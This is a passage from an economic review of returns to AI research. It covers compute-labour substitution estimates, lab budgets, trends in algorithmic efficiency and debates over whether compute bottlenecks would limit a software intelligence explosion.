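Research input is hard to measure because fields and companies use ideas developed elsewhere. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses "residual connections" inspired by work in computer vision, and a count of language papers misses that work. OpenAI likewise builds on academic research that does not appear in its payroll. Ho and Whitfill think that labour and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. If so, a broader measure of input would grow more slowly and r would be higher. For example, if half the relevant research happened outside the lab and grew at a rate of 0.3 a year, r would rise from 0.96 to 1.5.

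But outside ideas may matter less than their number suggests, because many have never been tested at the scale of a frontier model. The size of the correction depends on how much of a lab's progress came from outside, and nobody has a good measure of that.

Counts of papers or authors also depend on where the boundaries of a field are drawn. In the computer-vision estimate, the number of researchers nearly doubled each year, partly because deep learning was new and started from a small base. If the true research workforce grew half as fast, r would be 2.9 instead of 1.45. But the count also omits experiment compute, which biases r in the opposite direction. If compute in computer vision had grown as fast as OpenAI's later did, and had a weight of two-thirds, r would fall to about 0.9. These two errors may or may not cancel, and the published intervals account for neither.

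Headcounts are also an imperfect measure of research input because researchers differ in ability. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that part of the apparent depletion of ideas is a fall in the average researcher's ability. The share of the US workforce in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people were already researchers, the newcomers would have lowered average ability and output per researcher, even if ideas were no harder to find.

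Nobody observes research ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings with a model in which people choose whether to go to college and whether to enter research. One important piece of evidence is that people who leave research for other jobs earn less than researchers who stay, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less able than its average member. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because college education expanded. In a later version of the paper, which uses data to 2021, they again find a fall of about half and conclude that, after adjusting for ability, research productivity has declined half as much as earlier studies found.

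Patent records give similar evidence. In a 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu compare inventors early in their careers. Those who received their first patent in the 2010s got about 40% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after controlling for year, technology and number of co-authors. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that there are other explanations: later inventors may gain less from experience, for example because they must learn more before they can contribute anything new. This "burden of knowledge" would be a kind of depletion, so the patent results don't fully distinguish weaker researchers from harder problems.

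The distinction matters for long-run forecasts because average researcher ability stops falling once the research workforce stops growing as a share of the population, while depletion of ideas continues. In the models that Ekerdt and Wu consider, separating the two makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, equivalent to multiplying r by 1.85. Even a correction of that size would raise r for the US economy only from 0.32 to about 0.6.

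The correction is probably small for OpenAI, because staff account for only a third of research effort. If every doubling of staff had lowered average ability by 10%, r would rise from 0.96 to about 0.99. Adding AI researchers would not lower average ability in this way, because copies of one model are equally able. A forecast for AI labour should therefore remove this effect from any r estimated from human researchers.

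### The case that ideas are not getting harder to find

The *Asterisk* essay's more basic objection to Bloom and colleagues is that productivity is a poor measure of ideas. If agricultural researchers keep inventing better seeds but farmers do not buy them, yields stagnate, and an economist who infers the supply of ideas from yields will wrongly conclude that research has become less productive.

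The essay draws on *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2025), which follows US firms over 45 years and separately studies the link from research spending to patents and the link from patents to growth. Patents per unit of research input have risen. The relationship between a firm's growth in patents and its growth in labour productivity has stayed fairly steady, but the part of firms' growth that patents do not explain has declined.

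Many of the patents in a simple count could be trivial, so Fort and colleagues also count "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. According to an essay in Asterisk, firms now produce three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977. The essay attributes the slowdown to less productive firms gaining market share from more productive ones, so that good ideas benefit the economy as a whole less.

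Erdil and colleagues point out that changes in patent law can alter the number of patents without any change in research. The average patent's effect on its owner's share price has fallen. *Asterisk* cites this as further evidence that markets reward innovation less, but it could also mean that the ideas are becoming less valuable.

People also disagree about what it means for ideas to get harder to find. Clancy uses the example of US corn, where research effort stayed roughly constant from 1980 to 2008 and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Some people would say that ideas got no harder to find, because the same effort kept producing the same gain. Bloom and colleagues would say that they did, because growth slowed from 1.5% to 1.0% a year as yields rose. In the equation for research, a constant absolute gain from constant effort corresponds to a β of 1. By the definition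 used for AI, this is substantial depletion, because a lab cares about proportional savings in compute. The number of patents per researcher can therefore stay steady even when depletion in this sense is strong.

Clancy discusses an objection from Guzey and Rischel that progress consists mainly of new technologies rather than improvements to old ones. For example, breeding faster horses got harder, but people invented cars. Bloom and colleagues' evidence from medicine partly answers this objection, because years of life saved depend on successive technologies, from antibiotics to gene therapy, and each further year has still required more research. Clancy concludes that, with few exceptions, steady proportional progress has needed ever more research effort, but that the cause could be research institutions rather than a shortage of ideas.

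The argument about markets is weak when applied to AI software, because algorithmic efficiency is measured by the compute needed to train a model to a given standard, whether or not anyone buys the product. Guzey and Rischel's objection is more relevant, since measuring the time saved in reaching an old standard may not capture a new kind of capability.

Some of the apparent depletion of ideas in the wider economy may instead be a shortage of research labour. Ekerdt (2024), in *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth*, attributes at least 77% of the growth in US ideas since the early 1960s to inputs other than labour, such as equipment. These inputs have grown much faster than the number of researchers. This imbalance slows the growth of ideas if labour and equipment are complements (σ below 1), as Ekerdt's estimates suggest.

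### How much r reveals about the limit

The OpenAI figures can be used to check directly what can be inferred from r, by changing only the weight on compute, γ. Ho and Whitfill put γ between 0.59 and 0.75. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, use 0.20, which they derive from payroll's share of the output of US research organisations. Their figure is for a whole industry in 2017 and probably fits a frontier lab badly.

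| Weight on compute (γ) | r with compute and staff both growing | r with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (only compute matters) | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 1.17 | 0.94 |
| 0 (only labour matters) | 1.29 | 1.29 |

The middle column barely changes because compute and staff both grew quickly, so how one averages them makes little difference. An observer would therefore find an r of about 1 whether progress was limited by compute, labour or a mixture of the two. The last column ranges from no benefit to a value above the threshold for an explosion, and the growth rates provide no basis for choosing between the rows.

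If raw compute and labour are the right inputs, and the growth rates are correct, r with compute fixed cannot exceed 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3, whatever the weight. A software intelligence explosion would then require labour to have produced nearly all the progress, unless the progress figure is too low or the staff figure overstates the growth of useful labour.

The table also assumes that σ is 1. If σ were below 1, labour's weight would shrink as AI researchers multiplied, and r with compute fixed would fall towards zero even if it started above 1. If σ were above 1, r would rise. We can learn almost nothing about how r would change from past growth in its numerator and denominator, because no lab has yet multiplied its labour a thousandfold while its compute stayed fixed.

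The depletion estimate also changes if we count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Suppose that training compute grew as fast as OpenAI's total compute, so that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant. With a weight of two-thirds on experiments, research effort then grew at only 0.28 a year, through extra staff, and r is 3.9, which implies much weaker depletion than the original 0.96. Even with compute fixed, r would be 1.3. But Whitfill and Wu found almost no substitution between labour and compute when they measured experiments this way, so the higher r might be of very little help to a lab with a fixed number of chips.

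## Evidence from what labs spend on compute and staff

Prices may help show how easily labour can replace compute, which growth rates don't. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and how much labs increased compute per researcher in response should reveal σ, the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu used this reasoning to make the first estimate of σ for frontier AI labs.

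### From prices to σ

Let w be the cost of a researcher and p the price of a unit of compute. A lab wants to reach some level of research effort at the lowest total cost, wL + pK. At the cheapest mix, the effort from an extra unit of compute, relative to the effort from an extra researcher, equals their relative price, p/w. In the CES formula this condition is:

**[γ/(1−γ)] · (K/L)^(−1/σ) = p/w**

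Solving for K/L and taking logarithms gives a straight line:

**log(K/L) = σ · log(w/p) + σ · log[γ/(1−γ)]**

If γ is constant, so is the last term, and regressing the log of compute per researcher on the log of the relative price should give σ as the slope.

The second version replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments, E = x · K/T. Here x is the number of useful small tests that a lab can run with the compute of one full-scale test. Each experiment costs pT/x, and the same steps with this price lead to:

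**log(K/L) = σ · log(w/p) + (1−σ) · log T + constant**

Training compute, T, now appears separately because every experiment takes more compute as frontier models get bigger. If σ is 0, the lab runs a fixed number of experiments per researcher, so compute per researcher must grow in proportion to T.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu's sample covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It has 27 observations, each for one lab in one year, including 11 for DeepMind. The headcounts include all staff, not just researchers. The best pay data come from company accounts, and the rest come from job postings and salary websites. The price of compute is based on cloud rental rates. Each lab has its own constant in the regression, so the estimates depend on how each lab changed over time.

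| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Standard errors are in brackets. A σ of 2.58 means that if pay rises by half relative to the price of compute, a lab will use nearly three times as much compute per employee as before. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

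The two versions give different results because raw compute got cheaper over the decade, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to pay. Experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than compute prices fell. Over the same period, labs shifted their spending from staff towards compute. This looks like easy substitution of cheaper compute for staff in the first version, but like spending on something labs could not do without in the second.

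Both estimates are less certain once Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in the underlying data, which roughly doubles the standard errors, to 0.66 and 0.42. A true σ of 0.7 would then be within two standard errors of the second estimate. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the fourth row is below 1. By their own criterion, that makes compute and labour complements even in the raw-compute version.

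In the raw-compute estimate, any other change that made labs use more compute also looks like a response to cheaper compute. Between 2014 and 2024, labs learned that models keep improving as they get larger. If that discovery raised γ, the importance of compute in research, labs would have bought more compute per researcher at any given price, and the increase would appear in the regression as substitution.

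This version also leaves out better algorithms. If they let a lab run more experiments on the same chips, the effective price of experiments fell faster than p did. If w/p rose at a continuous rate of 0.4 a year, a σ of 2.58 corresponds to compute per researcher growing at 1.03. Adding efficiency growth of 1.1 to both rates gives a σ of 2.13/1.5, or about 1.4. This correction always moves the estimate towards 1, but never past it.

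### The assumption behind the second estimate

Whitfill and Wu had no data on experiment compute. The news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's spending on research compute was a third of its spending on training compute in 2024, so they set K to T/3 for every lab in every year. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments:

**E = x · (T/3)/T = x/3**

No lab in the data can ever run more or fewer of them, whatever happens to prices.

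The effect on σ follows from putting T/3 into the left side of the regression:

**log(K/L) = log T − log 3 − log L**

Log T is now on both sides of the equation. The log T on the right exactly accounts for the one on the left, so only headcount remains to be explained. The estimated σ is the percentage by which headcount is lower when w/p is 1% higher and training compute is the same, so it contains no information about experiments.

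Suppose that the true σ is 1 and that, whenever the price of compute halves relative to pay, labs double their experiment compute and keep their headcount the same. The regression can't detect the extra experiments, because K is set to T/3 in the data. Since headcount doesn't change, the regression estimates σ as zero. The estimate would be clearly positive only if labs had employed fewer people when compute was cheap, but these labs were growing fast. This method would therefore produce an estimate near zero for a wide range of true values of σ.

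Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The problem also undermines an argument for preferring it. They point out that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the coefficient on w/p, yet the coefficient fell from 2.58 to −0.10. But when K is T/3, adding T controls for the main component of the dependent variable, so the coefficient would probably fall sharply whichever version was correct. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

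### How labs divide their compute

Whitfill and Wu assumed that compute outside final training runs costs a third as much as the final runs, which looks wrong for OpenAI. According to the press reports behind this ratio, the company spent $3 billion on "training" compute in 2024 and $1 billion on "research" compute, after spreading the research cost over several years. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes the two. In October 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI assumed that the research cost was spread over two years, which makes it $2 billion, and combined the two categories into $5 billion of research and development. About $0.5 billion of this went to the final training runs of released models, so compute outside those runs cost about nine times as much as the runs themselves.

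Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two Chinese companies that published accounts when they listed on the stock market. Final runs took 22.6% of spending on compute for research and development at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Without one video model family, the MiniMax figure would be about 12%. The shares of actual computation may differ from these shares of spending, because chips sit idle more during experiments than during final runs.

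An error in the ratio biases σ only if it changes over time, because the regression's constant absorbs any error that is the same factor every year. The ratio probably has changed over time. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's research and development compute spending would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. There is no such comparison for the decade that Whitfill and Wu studied.

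The definition of experiment compute also affects the cost-share rule, by which compute's share of the research budget equals its elasticity. The Information put OpenAI's 2024 salaries at about $700 million. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is 40% of total pay at AI labs, which would bring staff costs to $1.75 billion. Compute's share of OpenAI's research budget then depends on which figures one uses:

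| What counts as experiment compute | Salaries only | Total pay |
|---|---|---|
| "Research" compute as reported ($1 billion) | 59% | 36% |
| "Research" compute as Epoch AI adjusts it ($2 billion) | 74% | 53% |
| All research and development compute outside final runs ($4.5 billion) | 87% | 72% |

The figure in the last row is probably too high, since some of that compute generated training data or trained models that OpenAI never released. Even so, the range is wide enough to change r substantially. With the OpenAI growth rates that Ho and Whitfill used and compute held fixed, r is 0.70 at a compute share of 36% and 0.12 at a share of 87%.

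The accounts of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are clearer. In the first three quarters of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development compute and $48 million on staff, according to Epoch AI. Z.ai spent $183 million on compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of the year. Excluding final training runs, compute makes up about 70% of each company's spending on compute and staff. That share would be higher if the staff costs covered only researchers. But both companies follow the frontier, so they may need a different mix of compute and staff from the labs that lead it.

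### An estimate that does not use budgets

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) looked at research results instead of spending. They measured how much each of 136 published computer-vision models improved on the standard models of its time, then related that improvement to the compute used to train the model and the quality of the research team. They scored team quality with a neural network trained on the records of 49,251 machine-learning papers.

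In the combined data, 1% more compute was associated with 0.15% to 0.18% more progress, and 1% more human capital with 0.28% to 0.30% more. The elasticities from all their models imply that a cost-minimising lab would spend 29% to 44% of its budget on compute. To estimate σ, they added a term for the imbalance between the two inputs. If compute and human capital are complements, a strong team with little compute, or a weak team with a lot, should do worse than the Cobb-Douglas formula predicts. They found almost no such penalty, and their estimates of σ cluster tightly around 1.

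This avoids the problem of unknown budgets, but the data measure the compute used to train each paper's published model, which is closer to T than to K. A bigger model usually scores better even if it contains no new idea. The estimate is therefore better evidence of whether talent and model size can replace each other in getting a good score than of whether talent can replace experiments. The formula for σ is also an approximation that works best when σ is close to 1.

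### How much unlimited labour could add

To find the most that labour alone could add when σ is below 1, let L grow without end in the CES formula. Because the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, the labour term shrinks to zero and leaves:

**F = γ^(−σ/(1−σ)) · K**

If both inputs and effort start at 1, this is the largest factor by which labour alone can raise research effort. With γ at 0.5, it equals 2^(σ/(1−σ)). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an analysis by Tom Davidson, uses the exponent, written ρ, instead of σ. This ρ is unrelated to the correlation ρ used earlier. At ρ = −0.2, σ is about 0.83 and the ceiling is 2^5, or 32.

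Davidson sets γ to 0.5 throughout. When both inputs start at 1, however, γ is compute's share of the budget, and the accounts above suggest that it may be much higher. The ceiling is very sensitive to it:

| σ (ρ) | Compute share 36% | 50% | 72% | 87% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (−1) | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.71 (−0.4) | 13 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.83 (−0.2) | 165 | 32 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.91 (−0.1) | 27,000 | 1,024 | 27 | 4.0 |

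These are limits on research effort. If researchers also get in each other's way (λ below 1), the limit on the speed of progress is lower still. At λ = 0.5, the limit falls from 32 to 5.7.

### Davidson's case for weak bottlenecks

Economists' estimates of σ for other parts of the economy imply low ceilings on how much extra labour could speed up AI research. One estimate for US manufacturing is 0.7, which with equal weights would limit the speed-up to five- or sixfold, even with unlimited labour. Davidson argues that such estimates are a poor guide to AI because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, not the factor of thousands in question here. Estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Fast AI researchers might make such changes in days or weeks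 rather than the years that factories need.

The economic estimates cover only the effect of having more workers, but AIs doing research could also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was sixfold, slightly more than *unlimited* labour could achieve at a σ of 0.71 with equal weights, so either the guess is too high or that model is wrong.

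Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. A lab with abundant labour could design better and smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of its software. Davidson thinks this would allow at least a tenfold speed-up, and therefore puts σ between 0.83 and 1. This part of the case is a judgement about what AI researchers could do with the same chips, and a sceptic who doubts they could do so much has no reason to accept the higher σ.

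Within that range, Davidson expects bottlenecks to matter little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the formula with equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour already raises effort only about tenfold at σ = 0.83, compared with 32-fold at σ = 1.

### Does history rule out a low σ?

A critic of Davidson's analysis offered a stronger argument against a low σ. In the 13 years after AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while research labour grew by only three or four. Compute per unit of labour rose at least 10,000-fold. If σ were well below 1, labour should have become a severe limit long ago, and extra compute should now add almost nothing to progress.

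The cost-share rule predicts how compute's share of spending should have changed. If compute and labour had equal weight in 2012, compute's share should have fallen to 14% by now at σ = 0.83, and to 2.5% at σ = 0.71. Its actual share is well above both figures. A σ this low fits a share of 70% today only if compute was a far tighter limit in 2012, with a share of 94% at σ = 0.83 or 99% at σ = 0.71. That would mean extra researchers were almost useless at a time when small teams were making rapid progress.

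Davidson conceded that this is evidence against the simple model, but said it is much weaker evidence if the input is near-frontier experiments. Their number has not grown by orders of magnitude, because training runs grew along with compute. Davidson guessed that it had fallen slightly, while labour, adjusted for quality and duplication, had grown about tenfold. If experiments started at 50% of the budget and σ is 0.71, that change would raise their share to 72%. This is close to the share in the recent accounts, so the history of lab spending is compatible with a serious bottleneck.

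Davidson's original analysis included a separate argument against this version. If near-frontier experiments were the limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed as their number fell over ten years, and it did not. But labour was growing at the same time. At σ = 0.71 with equal weights, halving the number of experiments while multiplying labour by ten still raises research effort by almost half. Progress could therefore have continued without slowing, at least if ideas were not getting much harder to find.

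The remaining disagreement is over x, the value of small experiments. If labs keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, x rises and labs can run more useful experiments on the same chips. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolation from very small scales already works, but that small experiments may reveal little about what happens at ever larger scales. They consider the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed.

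### Pay and the shortage of chips

Researchers and compute are both scarce enough that labs pay heavily for more of each. Meta raised pay for leading AI researchers so much that one participant in the debate put its salaries within a factor of ten of its compute spending. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If extra researchers added nothing without more experiments, labs would have little reason to compete for them.

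High pay for a few people may indicate a shortage of exceptional researchers more than a shortage of labour in general. If a lab could replace a star with several ordinary researchers, it would not pay the star far more than all of them combined. But pay can also overstate a researcher's effect on progress. Hiring famous researchers helps a company raise money from investors who can't judge research ability. A lab may also pay a lot for a small speed-up because being slightly ahead of its rivals is so profitable. The profit from being ahead raises the value of compute just as much, so it should not distort how a lab divides its budget between compute and researchers.

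Chips are scarce in a different way, because labs cannot always buy more at the going price. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the company's filing for a stock-market listing, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised. Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes access to compute as critical to the company's success. Even so, Anthropic devoted at most 27% of its compute spending to paying customers in the first half of 2026, down from at most 38% in 2025, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Customers already faced usage limits, so Anthropic was probably giving up revenue to keep chips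 for other purposes, including research.

The cost-share rule fails under this kind of rationing. If a lab can't buy as many chips as it wants, the last chip is worth more to it than the price, and compute's share of the budget is lower than its elasticity. Suppose compute takes 70% of a research budget but each chip is worth twice its price to the lab. Compute's elasticity is then 1.4/(1.4 + 0.3), or about 0.82. Limits on hiring can have the opposite effect, making compute's budget share higher than its elasticity. New staff take up the time of existing staff, so a lab that is doubling in size each year may stop hiring even though another researcher would still add more than their pay.

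Labs may also misjudge what they need. One critic of Whitfill and Wu guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would make progress 1.5 times as fast, while doubling its chips would make it only 1.18 times as fast. This implies that labour's elasticity is about 2.5 times compute's, so under the rule Anthropic would spend 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute and at most $2.9 billion on staff. Either the guesses are badly wrong or Anthropic's budget does not follow the rule.

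Budgets since 2024 are even harder to interpret, because labs now also use chips to run AI agents that do research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes compute's share of research spending as an indicator of automation, because it should rise as AI takes over work from people. A rising share could therefore mean that labs are running more experiments or that they are using more AI labour. Labs would have to report their spending on research agents separately to show which is happening, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on that spending.

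## Studies of the trend in algorithmic efficiency

Estimating the returns to research requires a growth rate for algorithmic efficiency, A, and many estimates use threefold a year, a figure from a 2024 study. Later estimates of the growth rate range from about 1.5-fold to 20-fold a year. Some of the measured growth may come from larger training runs instead of new ideas, which would change what researchers can infer from the trend about depletion.

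### Two ways to measure the trend

The simpler method is to pick a level of capability, such as a benchmark score, and track the least training compute that reached it at each date. Ho calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. It makes few assumptions, but few models with known training compute reach the same level, so a single pair of models can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, algorithmic efficiency would grow by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

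The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. A basic version is:

**capability = a + b · log T + c · t**

T is training compute and t is the release date in years. The coefficient b measures how much capability rises per unit increase in log T, and c measures how much it rises each year at constant compute. A year of software progress raises capability as much as increasing log T by c/b, so c/b is the growth rate of A. This method uses all the data, but it gives wrong estimates if the equation is wrong.

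Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a more detailed model of this kind in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, they estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months. That is an efficiency gain of a little under threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold over the period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, from a 2024 study. But the 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, and its data end before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

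### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Three later studies include some gains from post-training, the stages after pretraining. Aaron Scher (2025) drew lines on a graph. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many benchmarks into one capability scale, then tried several methods. The third is Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's study of time horizons. The table also includes Ho's best guess from February 2026 and Tadepalli's estimate, published in October.

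| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly growth of A | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), simple regression | Mostly pretraining | 20-fold | 7 to 40 (95%) |
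| Scher (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Ho's guess (February 2026) | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| Tadepalli (October 2026) | Running models and training them | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |

Ho's estimate is higher than the 2024 study's partly because it includes post-training. On some science and mathematics benchmarks, the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute, though the models cost more to run. There is too little public data on post-training compute to fit a trend, so the tenfold figure is a judgement that Ho says might change from one day to the next.

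Tadepalli's estimate is lower mainly because it measures something different. Half of its weight is on the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. Prices for open models suggest that this compute fell about 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The other half is the average of three estimates of growth in training efficiency, one of which is only 9% a year.

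Two other sources from the second half of 2026 do little to narrow the range. *The Closing Window* (2026) quotes existing estimates of three- to 60-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain at GPT-2's level from 2019 to 2026, which works out at about 2.5-fold a year.

Most of the newer central estimates are higher than the old one, but this is weak evidence that progress has accelerated, because the newer estimates cover more stages of training, use different measures of capability and depend on uncertain compute figures for models released since 2024. Ho thinks progress may have sped up recently. Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress if labs train their models to do well on them, though Ho expects this error to be fairly small.

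### When some labs have better software

The basic equation treats all labs as equally efficient at any given date. Parker Whitfill objected to this assumption in a 2025 note on selection bias. Labs differ in software quality, and if those differences are correlated with differences in compute, the regression confounds their effects.

Suppose that A triples every year while frontier training compute grows 4.5-fold, and that one lab uses ten times as much compute as its rival. If the bigger lab's software is also three times as efficient, its models perform as if it had 30 times the compute. A regression that estimates b by comparing the two labs attributes the whole difference to compute. It then attributes too little of each year's improvement to software, and A appears to grow only 1.3-fold a year. If the bigger lab's software is instead a third as efficient as its rival's, the regression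 underestimates the effect of compute, and A appears to grow 32-fold a year.

The bias can therefore make estimates too high or too low. Ho accepts that it might have made the growth rate in the 2024 paper up to nine times too high, and calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

One remedy is to give each developer its own constant in the regression. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It found that labs do differ, as Whitfill argued, with some developers up to 61 times as efficient as others. Even within one developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

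After removing the differences between developers, Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress had raised efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of their sample, or about 3.5-fold a year from midpoint to midpoint. So progress still seems fast after accounting for Whitfill's objection. But the correction is incomplete because it assumes that each developer's advantage stays constant over time.

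Estimates from the same data depend heavily on the method used. Among major developers, the smallest training run that reached a score of 15% on a general knowledge test shrank 50-fold in about two years. With small developers included, it shrank almost 8,000-fold. Both figures follow the most efficient model at each date, so they include any advantages specific to its developer, which the 7.5-fold figure excludes.

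### Gains that grow with scale

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs look fairly similar. Ho finds a gain that large hard to explain by new algorithms alone.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) retrained old designs to look for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. It began with ablation experiments, which replace one part of a model with an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss (its error in predicting text it has not seen). The parts tested included the optimiser, which adjusts the model during training, and the method of encoding word order.

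Most of the individual changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern model with an LSTM, the standard design for language models before the Transformer was introduced in 2017. Together, the changes reduced compute 7.9-fold, far less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Adding published estimates of the savings from better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word, brought the total to 76-fold and left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

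They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

**Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 · T^(−0.093)**

**LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 · T^(−0.067)**

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. To match a Transformer trained with compute T, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor proportional to T^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about T^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's training compute therefore multiplies this factor by about 2.4.

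In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at about 10^15 operations and 29-fold at about 3 × 10^16. (An earlier version of the paper gave 6.3 and 26.) The Transformer is a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that it saves a larger factor of compute in larger training runs. The improvements to it since 2017 appear to save a roughly constant factor in total, because a Transformer without them had almost the same exponent as the modern one, 0.089 against 0.093.

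The other scale-dependent change corrected the balance between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most extra compute on bigger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after one of their models. Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas, without training new models, to calculate the benefit of switching to Chinchilla scaling. Their equation gives a compute saving of about 1.2-fold at 10^20 operations, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and 7-fold at 10^23. These figures apply only if developers had been following the 2020 advice, and for many models nobody knows whether they were.

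Extending both results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which the paper takes as the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gives this reconstruction:

| Change, 2012–2023 | Efficiency gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Rebalancing of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

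Two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains from different innovations multiply. The total reconstructed gain, equivalent to about 2.1-fold a year, is smaller than the total estimated by Ho and colleagues by a factor of 6.5.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. Extrapolating from 3 × 10^16 operations to 1.3 × 10^22 extends the curves by more than five orders of magnitude, which magnifies any small error in the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction, while keeping the curves at their measured values at 10^16 operations. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, about four orders of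 magnitude beyond 1.3 × 10^22.

Another problem is that researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

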